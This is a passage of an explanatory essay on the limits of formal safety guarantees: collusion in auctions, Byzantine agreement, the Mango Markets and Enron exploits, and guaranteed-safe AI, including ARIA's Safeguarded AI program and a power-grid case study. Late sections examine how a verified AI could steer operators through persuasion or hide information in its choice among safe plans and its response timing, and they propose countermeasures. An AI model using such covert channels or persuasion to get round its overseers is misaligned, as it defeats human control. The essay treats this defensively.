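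These error rates matter more for some guarantees than for others. Strategy-proofness means that an applicant can't gain by lying, even if everyone else misreports their preferences. But a claim that the whole match reflects what people want depends on everyone reporting truthfully. If each of ten applicants independently has a 20% chance of misreporting, all ten lists are truthful only about 11% of the time.

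### Bidders who act together

Strategy-proofness also assumes that each participant acts alone. Suppose a painting is worth $100, $80 and $30 to three bidders. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays $80. If she persuades the second to stay away, she pays $30, and they can share the $50 she saves. The second bidder gives up nothing, since he would have lost anyway.

In a VCG auction, a group of bidders can win items for free by submitting false bids. Suppose a large company values a pair of licenses at $2 million, and two small companies each want one license, which they value at $0.5 million. If everyone bids honestly, the large company wins both licenses and pays $1 million. If each small company bids $2 million instead, the small companies win. Each winner pays the value the other bidders would have received without it, minus the value they receive now, as measured by their bids.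 For each small company, the first amount is $2 million, and its partner's false bid makes the second $2 million too, so it pays nothing.

Neither company would gain by exaggerating alone. If only one exaggerated, both would still win, but that company would pay $1.5 million for a license worth $0.5 million. The incentive theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't cover two companies that exaggerate together. The properties that Caminati and colleagues proved also hold in this rigged auction, which has one outcome, sells each license once and charges no negative prices.

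A designer could try to prove that collusion is unprofitable, but would need to know which participants can talk to each other, whether they can pay each other, and how likely they are to get caught.

### Agreement despite traitors

Some protocols assume nothing about what their worst participants want. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) asks how computers can agree on a message when some of them may send anything. It describes the computers as generals, some of them traitors. All loyal generals must end up with the same value, and if the sender is loyal, that must be the value the sender sent.

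If messages are unsigned and one of three machines is a traitor, no protocol can guarantee both that the loyal machines agree and that they follow a loyal sender's message. Suppose A sends "pay" to B, and C tells B that A sent "don't pay." B can't tell whether C is lying or A is a traitor that sent them different messages. B has to follow A's message if C is the liar, and because B can't tell the two cases apart, it has to follow A's message in both. By the same reasoning, C must always follow the message it got from A. So if A is the traitor, B pays and C doesn't, even though both are loyal.

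A fourth machine solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, each passes it to the other two, and all three take the majority of the values they hold.

- If D is the traitor, B holds "pay" from A, "pay" from C and perhaps a lie from D. The majority is "pay", and C reaches the same result.
- If A is the traitor, it may send three different values. But B, C and D relay them honestly, so all three hold the same set and reach the same decision.

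Tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 machines. With fewer, the machines could be divided into three groups of at most m. If a protocol worked for them, three machines could each simulate one group and withstand a traitor, which is impossible. With unforgeable signatures, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors, because a traitor can no longer invent a message from a loyal machine.

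This any-behavior guarantee still limits how many machines may misbehave. If each of four machines independently fails 1% of the time, more than one fails about 0.06% of the time. But if all four run the same faulty software, they can fail together. On an open network, one person may run hundreds of machines under different names, so cryptocurrency networks usually tie voting power to money or computing power. The assumption is then that no hostile group can acquire too much of either. The protocol also assumes that messages arrive, that receivers know who sent them, and that receivers can detect missing messages.

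Agreement doesn't ensure a good decision either. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but left "bad" undefined because it is hard to formalize. Suppose ten machines vote on whether to pay, and the seven loyal ones favor paying by four to three. If the three traitors vote against, the total becomes six to four against paying. The loyal machines then all agree not to pay, as the theorem guarantees, even though most of them favored paying.

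### When the code works and the money disappears

In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by programs on a blockchain. He used two accounts to trade futures on the platform's own token with himself, then bought enough of the token elsewhere to multiply its price. The programs valued his position at the new price and let him borrow other customers' deposits against it. When the price collapsed, the collateral no longer covered the loans. Eisenberg said he had used the protocol as designed.

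A verifier could have proved that nobody can borrow more than a set share of their collateral's current market value, and that property could have held throughout the attack. To prove that depositors will get their money back, designers also need to assume that pushing up the token's price costs more than the loans it makes available. Whether this incentive assumption holds depends on how much of the token other people are willing to sell. A fixed limit on all loans backed by the token would have capped the loss at any price, though the attack would still have been possible.

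### How bad can selfish choices get?

Some proofs assume that people will act selfishly and bound the harm this can cause. The price of anarchy compares the worst outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice with the best outcome a planner could arrange.

Suppose 100 drivers can take either of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow one takes 0.6 minutes for each car that uses it. If all 100 take the narrow road, they need 60 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching. A planner who sent 50 drivers down each road would reduce the time on the narrow one to 30 minutes and the average to 45. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the average time when drivers choose for themselves to the average under the best plan, here 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any road network if travel times rise linearly with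 traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

This result is impressive because it requires no information about who drives where, but it depends on how travel time rises with traffic. If the narrow road's travel time rises with the tenth power of traffic, still reaching 60 minutes with 100 cars, the best possible average is about 17 minutes, while the average when drivers choose selfishly is still 60. The guarantee also limits only the ratio between the two averages, so if the best possible average is three hours, a guarantee of 4/3 allows four hours.

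The theorem assumes that drivers know the travel times, care about nothing else and have reached an equilibrium, a pattern that none of them wants to leave. Barthe and colleagues point out that such equilibria are generally not unique, so people may need to coordinate to reach one. Later work extends many of these bounds to people who learn from experience but never reach an equilibrium. These people must still do about as well over time as they would have done with their best fixed choice, so the extended bounds don't cover a driver who blocks the narrow road on purpose.

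### What rules alone can secure

If a company lets an AI system order supplies, its payment software can refuse to spend more than $10,000 a day. The limit holds whether the system makes a mistake, a supplier deceives it or an employee misuses it. The software can also require approval with two of three secret keys for any larger payment. Both rules concern actions that the software controls, so a proof needs no model of what people want. But it does need to assume that nobody can pay through another account. The second rule also checks only the keys, not who is using them, so a thief with two keys could approve any payment.

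Welfare is harder to guarantee because it depends on how much people value the outcomes, and the rules can use only what people report. A school match may satisfy every stated preference as well as possible and still give a fifth of the applicants something they did not want. The rules also can't guarantee that people will trust them, and the parents in Denver and New Orleans disregarded correct advice.

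Rules can limit instability without removing its cause. Suppose a bank holds cash worth 20% of its deposits and lets customers withdraw at most 5% of all deposits a day. The cash lasts at least four days whatever the customers do, which gives the bank time to sell other assets. But customers who know about the limit have a reason to get in line on the first day, before any other sign of trouble.

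## Guaranteed-safe AI confined to domains with few people in the model

A spending limit can be proved with almost no model of people because it covers only what the payment software does. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want to prove more, including that a system's actions won't cause harm in the world. They agree that people are among the hardest things to model, so some would start with power grids, supply chains and software, where most of the model describes machines.

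### What the proponents say about people

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for the human part of a world model because they doubt that a highly accurate model of people could also be interpretable. They think a program that predicted people that well would itself be an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities. Checking the world model could then be as hard as checking the AI it was meant to keep safe. A list of possible behaviors avoids this problem because experts can read and check it even if they can't say which behavior will happen.

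One proof may also combine models of different quality. A developer might prove a property of a sensor that holds in every possible world, but use a weaker model of how people respond to the system. The overall guarantee then depends mostly on the weaker model. If the engineering model is wrong in one case in a million and the social model in one case in 100, the developer can guarantee a claim that needs both in only about 99% of cases.

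Two of the paper's own examples show how easily a world model can leave out human behavior. For a household robot that must adapt to its owner's needs and never harm anyone, the world model covers the layouts of homes and the constraints on the robot, but not what the residents do. For a system that diagnoses illnesses and recommends treatments, it covers the human body and environmental factors, but not whether patients report their symptoms accurately or take their medicine. The examples are brief sketches, so the omissions may not be deliberate, but a proof based on these models would leave out much of what goes wrong in real homes and clinics.

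Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* draws the limits more narrowly. She thinks the approach works best in domains that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't quickly grow into large ones, such as power grids, supply chains, and research and development. She considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out.

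She also excludes chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify safety formally for open-ended conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

### Limiting what the AI knows about people

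Ammann's restriction applies to the verifier's world model, so the AI being verified may still know a great deal about people. An earlier proposal would also limit that knowledge.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to work on safe AI that does not model people, partly because people could then check its work more independently. Suppose a city asks an AI to design a transit system, and experts review the designs. One design in ten is good, and the experts approve every good one. If the AI knows only about transit, perhaps 5% of the bad designs happen to look good, so an approved design has about a 69% chance of being good. If the AI also knows what impresses experts, half of the bad designs might look good, and the chance falls to about 18%, even though the experts are just as careful.

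Manipulation is another reason. An AI that can predict which mistakes people will make is already close to one that can exploit them.

But Kumar and Garrabrant also explain why human models are hard to avoid. The designer of a transit system has to know something about the people who ride it. Even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever wrote them. Without a model of what people want, somebody has to write a precise specification for every useful task by hand.

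A later proposal, called STEM AI, would train a powerful model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a model might predict how proteins fold or design new materials without learning how to deceive anyone. It could not help researchers align other AI systems with human wishes, though, because its safety would depend on having learned nothing about people. It might also make dangerous technology easier to build while leaving alignment unsolved. Human oversight would be harder too, because a model learns something about the people who correct it during training.

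### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of the restricted approach. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", a system that would let another AI act only after checking the action against a world model and a safety specification.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, listed criteria for choosing an early demonstration. Scientists should already understand the domain in principle, its difficulty should come from having many interacting parts, and small measurement errors should not swamp the predictions. The possible applications included balancing supply and demand on a power grid, forecasting demand, predicting epidemics under different policies, sorting patients by urgency and controlling robots around people. Several of these depend heavily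 on behavior that no science predicts well, as the record of epidemic forecasts shows.

Nine British teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models, which suggests that much of even a supply chain consists of human habit and knowledge.

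In November 2025, ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. By December 2026, it was instead putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann now directs the program, and Dalrymple advises it.

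Grid balancing and supply chains remain on the list of long-term aims, but the program is due to end in 2027. Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, also mentions models of epidemics and whole economies. For these, she suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. A verifier could show, for example, that an epidemic model never counts a patient twice and that its parts use the same infection rate, but not that people will behave as the model assumes. This aim is realistic, but it gives up the safety guarantee in the domains where human behavior matters most.

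ARIA says it changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not because anyone had shown that a grid can't be verified. Still, the change means that the restricted approach hasn't yet had its planned test in a physical system with customers and operators.

### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson, whose objections Ammann's essay quotes at length, argues that proofs will at best describe "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified properties of its onboard software, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model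 is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows that the difficulty of a safety proof depends on what it must prove. Both critics doubt that a synthesis machine could prove its products harmless to humans, since biologists understand too little about what DNA does in the body. Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied under Ammann's essay that the machine needs to prove only that it makes nothing outside an approved list. This is far easier to prove and requires no model of the body, but the experts who write the list must still make the hard biological judgments.

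Dalrymple and his coauthors respond to criticism of world models by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. This is true, and it helps with checking them. Radar data could show how often pilots broke the assumption in the collision avoidance proof because the proof stated a delay and an acceleration. But some strategies need stronger assumptions than others. A company that caps an AI's spending at $10,000 a day has to assume much less about people than one that wants to prove that the AI's purchases will never ruin a supplier.

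Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI is possible, adequate world models must be possible too. This is plausible for plans that depend on physics, because an AI that designs a working weapon must have a good model of the materials. But the argument is weak for plans that involve people. Suppose an attacker sends a fraudulent message to 1,000 employees, each of whom has a 1% chance of falling for it. The attack has a 99.996% chance of succeeding, even though the attacker has no idea who will fall for it. A defender who wants to prove that nobody will needs a model that covers all 1,000 people.

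An attacker can also adjust a plan as it unfolds and try again when something fails, while a proof has to cover the possible responses in advance. Even if a powerful AI contains an accurate model of people, that model may consist of billions of numbers that no auditor can interpret, which is the difficulty Dalrymple and his coauthors themselves identified.

A commenter on Ammann's essay objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but about general-purpose AI when arguing that they are urgent. Ammann connects the two by arguing that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do. But this would protect against unverified systems without changing the systems themselves.

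### A small error repeated 10,000 times

Small chances of an error in the world model add up over many steps. For the delivery robot, a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step lowered the guarantee to about 93% after an hour.

If the chance is one in 10,000 at each step, the same formula gives 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 10,000 steps. A grid controller that makes a decision every four seconds reaches 10,000 steps in just over 11 hours.

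The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays this low at every step as long as the model has been right so far. Without this condition, a model with a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step could still make exactly one error in every run of 10,000 steps, at a random step.

The real probability of safety may be much higher than the formula's lower limit, because many modeling errors do no harm. Errors may also cluster. If the model is either right all year or wrong all year, and the chance that it is wrong is one in 10,000, the guarantee stays at 99.99% however many steps the system takes. Developers can use this higher figure only if they have evidence that errors cluster in this way.

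To meet a 99% guarantee over a year, the four-second controller can have an error chance of at most about one in 800 million per step. Confirming that rate by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 years without an error. For an electrical transformer, engineers can rely on physics and laboratory tests instead. They have no comparable substitute for customers or traders, whose behavior would also change over those 300 years.

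Dalrymple and his coauthors suggest verifying an AI for a short period at a time and letting it continue only if a new proof succeeds. A ten-step proof holds with 99.9% probability, but the probability that 1,000 such proofs in a row all hold is again about 37%. Shorter periods help only if fresh measurements correct the model between proofs, or if a backup controller can take over in time. Ammann's essay describes a design with such a backup, which works much like the emergency maneuvers for automated cars. The AI's own plan then needs checking only a step or two ahead, but the backup still needs a sound model of its surroundings, including any people who could prevent its recovery.

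### Better provers and the same assumptions

AI has become much better at proving theorems since Ammann wrote her essay in early 2025. She already noted then that success rates on miniF2F, a test of formally stated competition problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. By late 2026, AI was also solving open research problems in mathematics.

These results support Ammann's expectation that AI would make verification take much less work. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would probably help with proofs, and doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. A prover might establish that a hospital will never run out of beds as long as admissions grow by at most 30% a week, but not that admissions will stay within that limit, because their growth depends on the disease and on what people do.

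Strong provers can still help indirectly. They may handle models with many more possible behaviors, so designers don't have to exclude cases such as a nurse making two mistakes just to finish the calculation. They can also search for the weakest assumption under which a proof succeeds, so researchers know what to measure. AI assistants can suggest missing cases and draft parts of the model for experts to review. These tools make assumptions about people easier to work with, but evidence for those assumptions still has to come from observing people.

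Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an AI keep measuring how well its world model fits reality while it works. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut that looks safe in its model because the model has no data on the forklifts that use the route. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has learned more. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, but it works better for forklift traffic than for traders who change their behavior once they know what the AI has learned.

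Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For a grid, many of those assumptions are about people.

### Testing the restriction on a power grid

A power grid is one of the best candidates for the restricted approach. Engineers have good equations for its physics, and operators already use computer models to run it. But a controller for a whole grid depends on customers' demand, operators' decisions and the market as well as the physics.

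Take the physics first. The alternating current in a European grid has a frequency of 50 cycles per second (50 hertz). If a power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. At first it falls at a rate of about

50 · P/(2E)

hertz per second, where P is the missing power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines in gigajoules. If E is 100 and a plant producing 1 gigawatt fails, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. Batteries that replace the whole gigawatt within one second stop the fall at about 49.75 hertz.

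Suppose the grid automatically starts disconnecting customers when its frequency falls to 49 hertz. A verifier could then prove that the grid's batteries are large enough to prevent disconnections after the loss of any single plant of up to 1 gigawatt. If 3 gigawatts disappear at once, the batteries are too small, and the frequency reaches 49 hertz after about one and a half seconds. The physics is the same in both cases, but whether 3 gigawatts can disappear together depends partly on the safety settings that plant owners have chosen and on whether they follow the rules.

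Demand is easier to model, as long as people act independently. If a million households each have a 1% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at any given moment, together they use about 20 megawatts, and the chance of being more than 1 megawatt from that is less than one in a million. This is the averaging Ammann has in mind. But if a football match ends and one household in five puts the kettle on, demand jumps to 400 megawatts. In 1990, British demand rose by about 2,800 megawatts after England lost a World Cup semifinal on penalties. Operators can prepare for such surges by checking the television schedule, so the model needs to include the events that make people act together.

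The purely physical limit on demand is too loose to be useful. If each of those million homes has a 10-kilowatt connection, together they could draw 10 gigawatts, perhaps ten times what they use on an ordinary evening. A grid built for that case would be very expensive.

Operators' decisions contributed to the blackout of April 28, 2025, which cut off power to mainland Spain and Portugal. Investigators found that as voltage rose, power plants disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The Spanish government's report attributed part of the problem to planning: a plant that was supposed to help control the voltage had become unavailable the day before, and the grid operator had not replaced it. The report also found that some plants did less to control the voltage than the rules required, and that others disconnected too early. The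 grid operator and the power companies blamed each other.

Better verification might have helped here by checking whether the remaining plants were enough to control the voltage, provided the model of the grid was sound and didn't assume that every plant would follow the rules. A proof about frequency alone would not have covered the danger. Disconnecting customers helps when power is short, but it tends to raise the voltage.

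Market behavior played a much larger part in California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. The state had opened its wholesale market to competition, but most households still paid frozen rates, so they had little reason to save power when it became scarce. By December 2000, wholesale power cost more than ten times as much as a year earlier. In January 2001, the grid operator ordered rolling blackouts, although demand was far below its summer peak.

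Drought, expensive natural gas and the sellers' own conduct all contributed to the increase. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed 59% of the rise in wholesale spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to market power, meaning sellers' ability to push prices above competitive levels. Traders at the energy company Enron also exploited the rules. In one scheme, the operator paid them for scheduling power opposite to the main flow on a crowded line, and they sent the power back over lines the operator didn't control. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt loop would earn $5,000 an hour without delivering power to anyone.

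A verified controller could have calculated everything correctly and still accepted those schedules. Its equations for the lines would have been right, but the inputs came from people who gained by misleading the operator. Adding the outside lines to the model would expose this loop, but not the next scheme someone invents.

### What can still be proved about the grid

How much a proof must assume about people depends on what it promises:

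| Promise | Main assumption about people |
|---|---|
| The controller never orders more power through a line than the line can carry | Nobody bypasses or alters the controller |
| The frequency stays above 49.7 hertz when a plant of up to 1 gigawatt fails | Plant owners' settings don't make several plants disconnect together, and demand doesn't jump at the same moment |
| The grid stays within its physical limits, if necessary by cutting off customers | Nobody blocks the switches, and plants follow the rules for voltage control |
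| Every customer always has power | Demand stays within a limit, plants deliver what they promised, and sellers keep selling |
| Electricity stays affordable | All of the above, and sellers don't exploit shortages |

The third promise comes closest to a guarantee that holds whatever customers do, because the controller can respond to any level of demand by disconnecting some of them. California's rolling blackouts were compatible with this promise, since the operator cut off some areas to keep the rest of the grid running, but the Iberian blackout was a collapse of the whole system and so was not. A guarantee against such a collapse would be very valuable, even though it would not determine who loses power or for how long.

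Engineers can also prove useful properties of the grid's software. Power stations and control centers used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall for these connections that could provably block every message without the right cryptographic signature, whether it comes from a teenager, a foreign government or a rogue AI. The proof doesn't require a model of the attackers' motives, but it assumes that they can't break the cryptography or steal a key.

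### How people return

Even if a world model leaves people out, people still read the AI's output, run the system, trade in response to it and decide what to use it for.

Suppose a verified AI recommends a plan for the grid every five minutes, and an operator decides whether to accept it. The verifier has proved that each plan is safe for the grid, but the proof doesn't cover how the AI's explanation affects the operator. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experiments didn't involve grid operators, who have training and instruments to check what they read, but the results make it hard to assume that text from a capable AI has no effect on the people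 who rely on it.

Ammann's essay proposes limiting the AI's influence by requiring a proof that its solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most planning problems have many acceptable solutions. If the AI can choose among 1,024 safe plans, each choice can convey ten bits. At one plan every five minutes, that is 2,880 bits a day, enough for about 360 characters of text.

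One reader asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message below some number of bits. This is a behavior bound, but nobody knows what the limit should be, and it probably depends on the person reading the message and the time available. The AI might also convey information through its response time. A simpler precaution is to have a small program choose among the safe plans by a fixed rule and show the operator no text from the AI, though the operator then loses the AI's explanation.

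Operators can also undo a guarantee by switching the system off, entering the wrong limits or overriding it in an emergency. Some airline crews fly with their collision avoidance system in the wrong mode, and a control room under pressure may make similar mistakes. If the AI handles all routine operation, operators will have had less practice when they have to take over.

Market participants can exploit the guarantee. Suppose a controller must buy 1,000 megawatts of reserve power to meet its guarantee, and all suppliers together have 1,050. A company that owns 100 of those megawatts knows that the others can supply only 950. It can charge almost any price for the remaining 50, because the controller has to buy them. A price cap would limit the cost, but the company might then sell its power elsewhere, and the controller would fail to meet its guarantee.

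Customers' machines may trade too. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project linked to Safeguarded AI, studies how AI agents could adjust the demand of many small devices to help balance the grid, and notes that a lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting such agents. If 200,000 electric cars each draw 7 kilowatts and their software reacts to the same fall in price, demand can jump by 1.4 gigawatts. The restricted approach has an advantage here over trying to predict drivers, because engineers can build a random delay into the chargers and verify it, but can't do the same for people who react to a price by hand.

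Finally, people choose how to use these tools. A tool that finds the safest way to disconnect customers could help an operator share out a shortage fairly, or help a government punish a rebellious city. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a tool that only gives advice can become an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and connects its answers to a robot. The original proof may not cover any of the resulting actions.

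### What the restriction gives up and what it protects

The restriction excludes much of what people now want from AI, including conversation, teaching, medical advice and negotiation. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit, verifiable software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that companies will therefore keep using unverified systems for them. Another reader of Ammann's essay asked what share of economically valuable work the approach could cover, but the essay gives no figure.

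The work could be worthwhile even if the share is small. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at more than £3 billion a year. If verified AI control reduced that by a tenth, it would save £300 million a year, about five times Safeguarded AI's entire budget. It might not save that much, because some of the cost comes from contracts and market rules that a better controller would not change.

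Protection against attacks may matter more than efficiency. In HACMS, an American military research program, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Verification used to take so much labor that few organizations could afford it. If AI makes it cheap, operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals could replace their most exposed software first. They would benefit even if nobody ever learned to verify a chatbot, because a verified component resists an attack whether it comes from a person or any kind of AI.

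This is a stronger case for the restricted approach than the hope that it will make general-purpose AI safe. It also suggests spending money on safeguards around employees who hold valid keys, since they become the easier target once attackers can no longer get through the firewall. Requiring two people to approve dangerous commands would help, as would an independent limit on what any approved command can do. The limit would protect the grid even if an AI persuaded both approvers.
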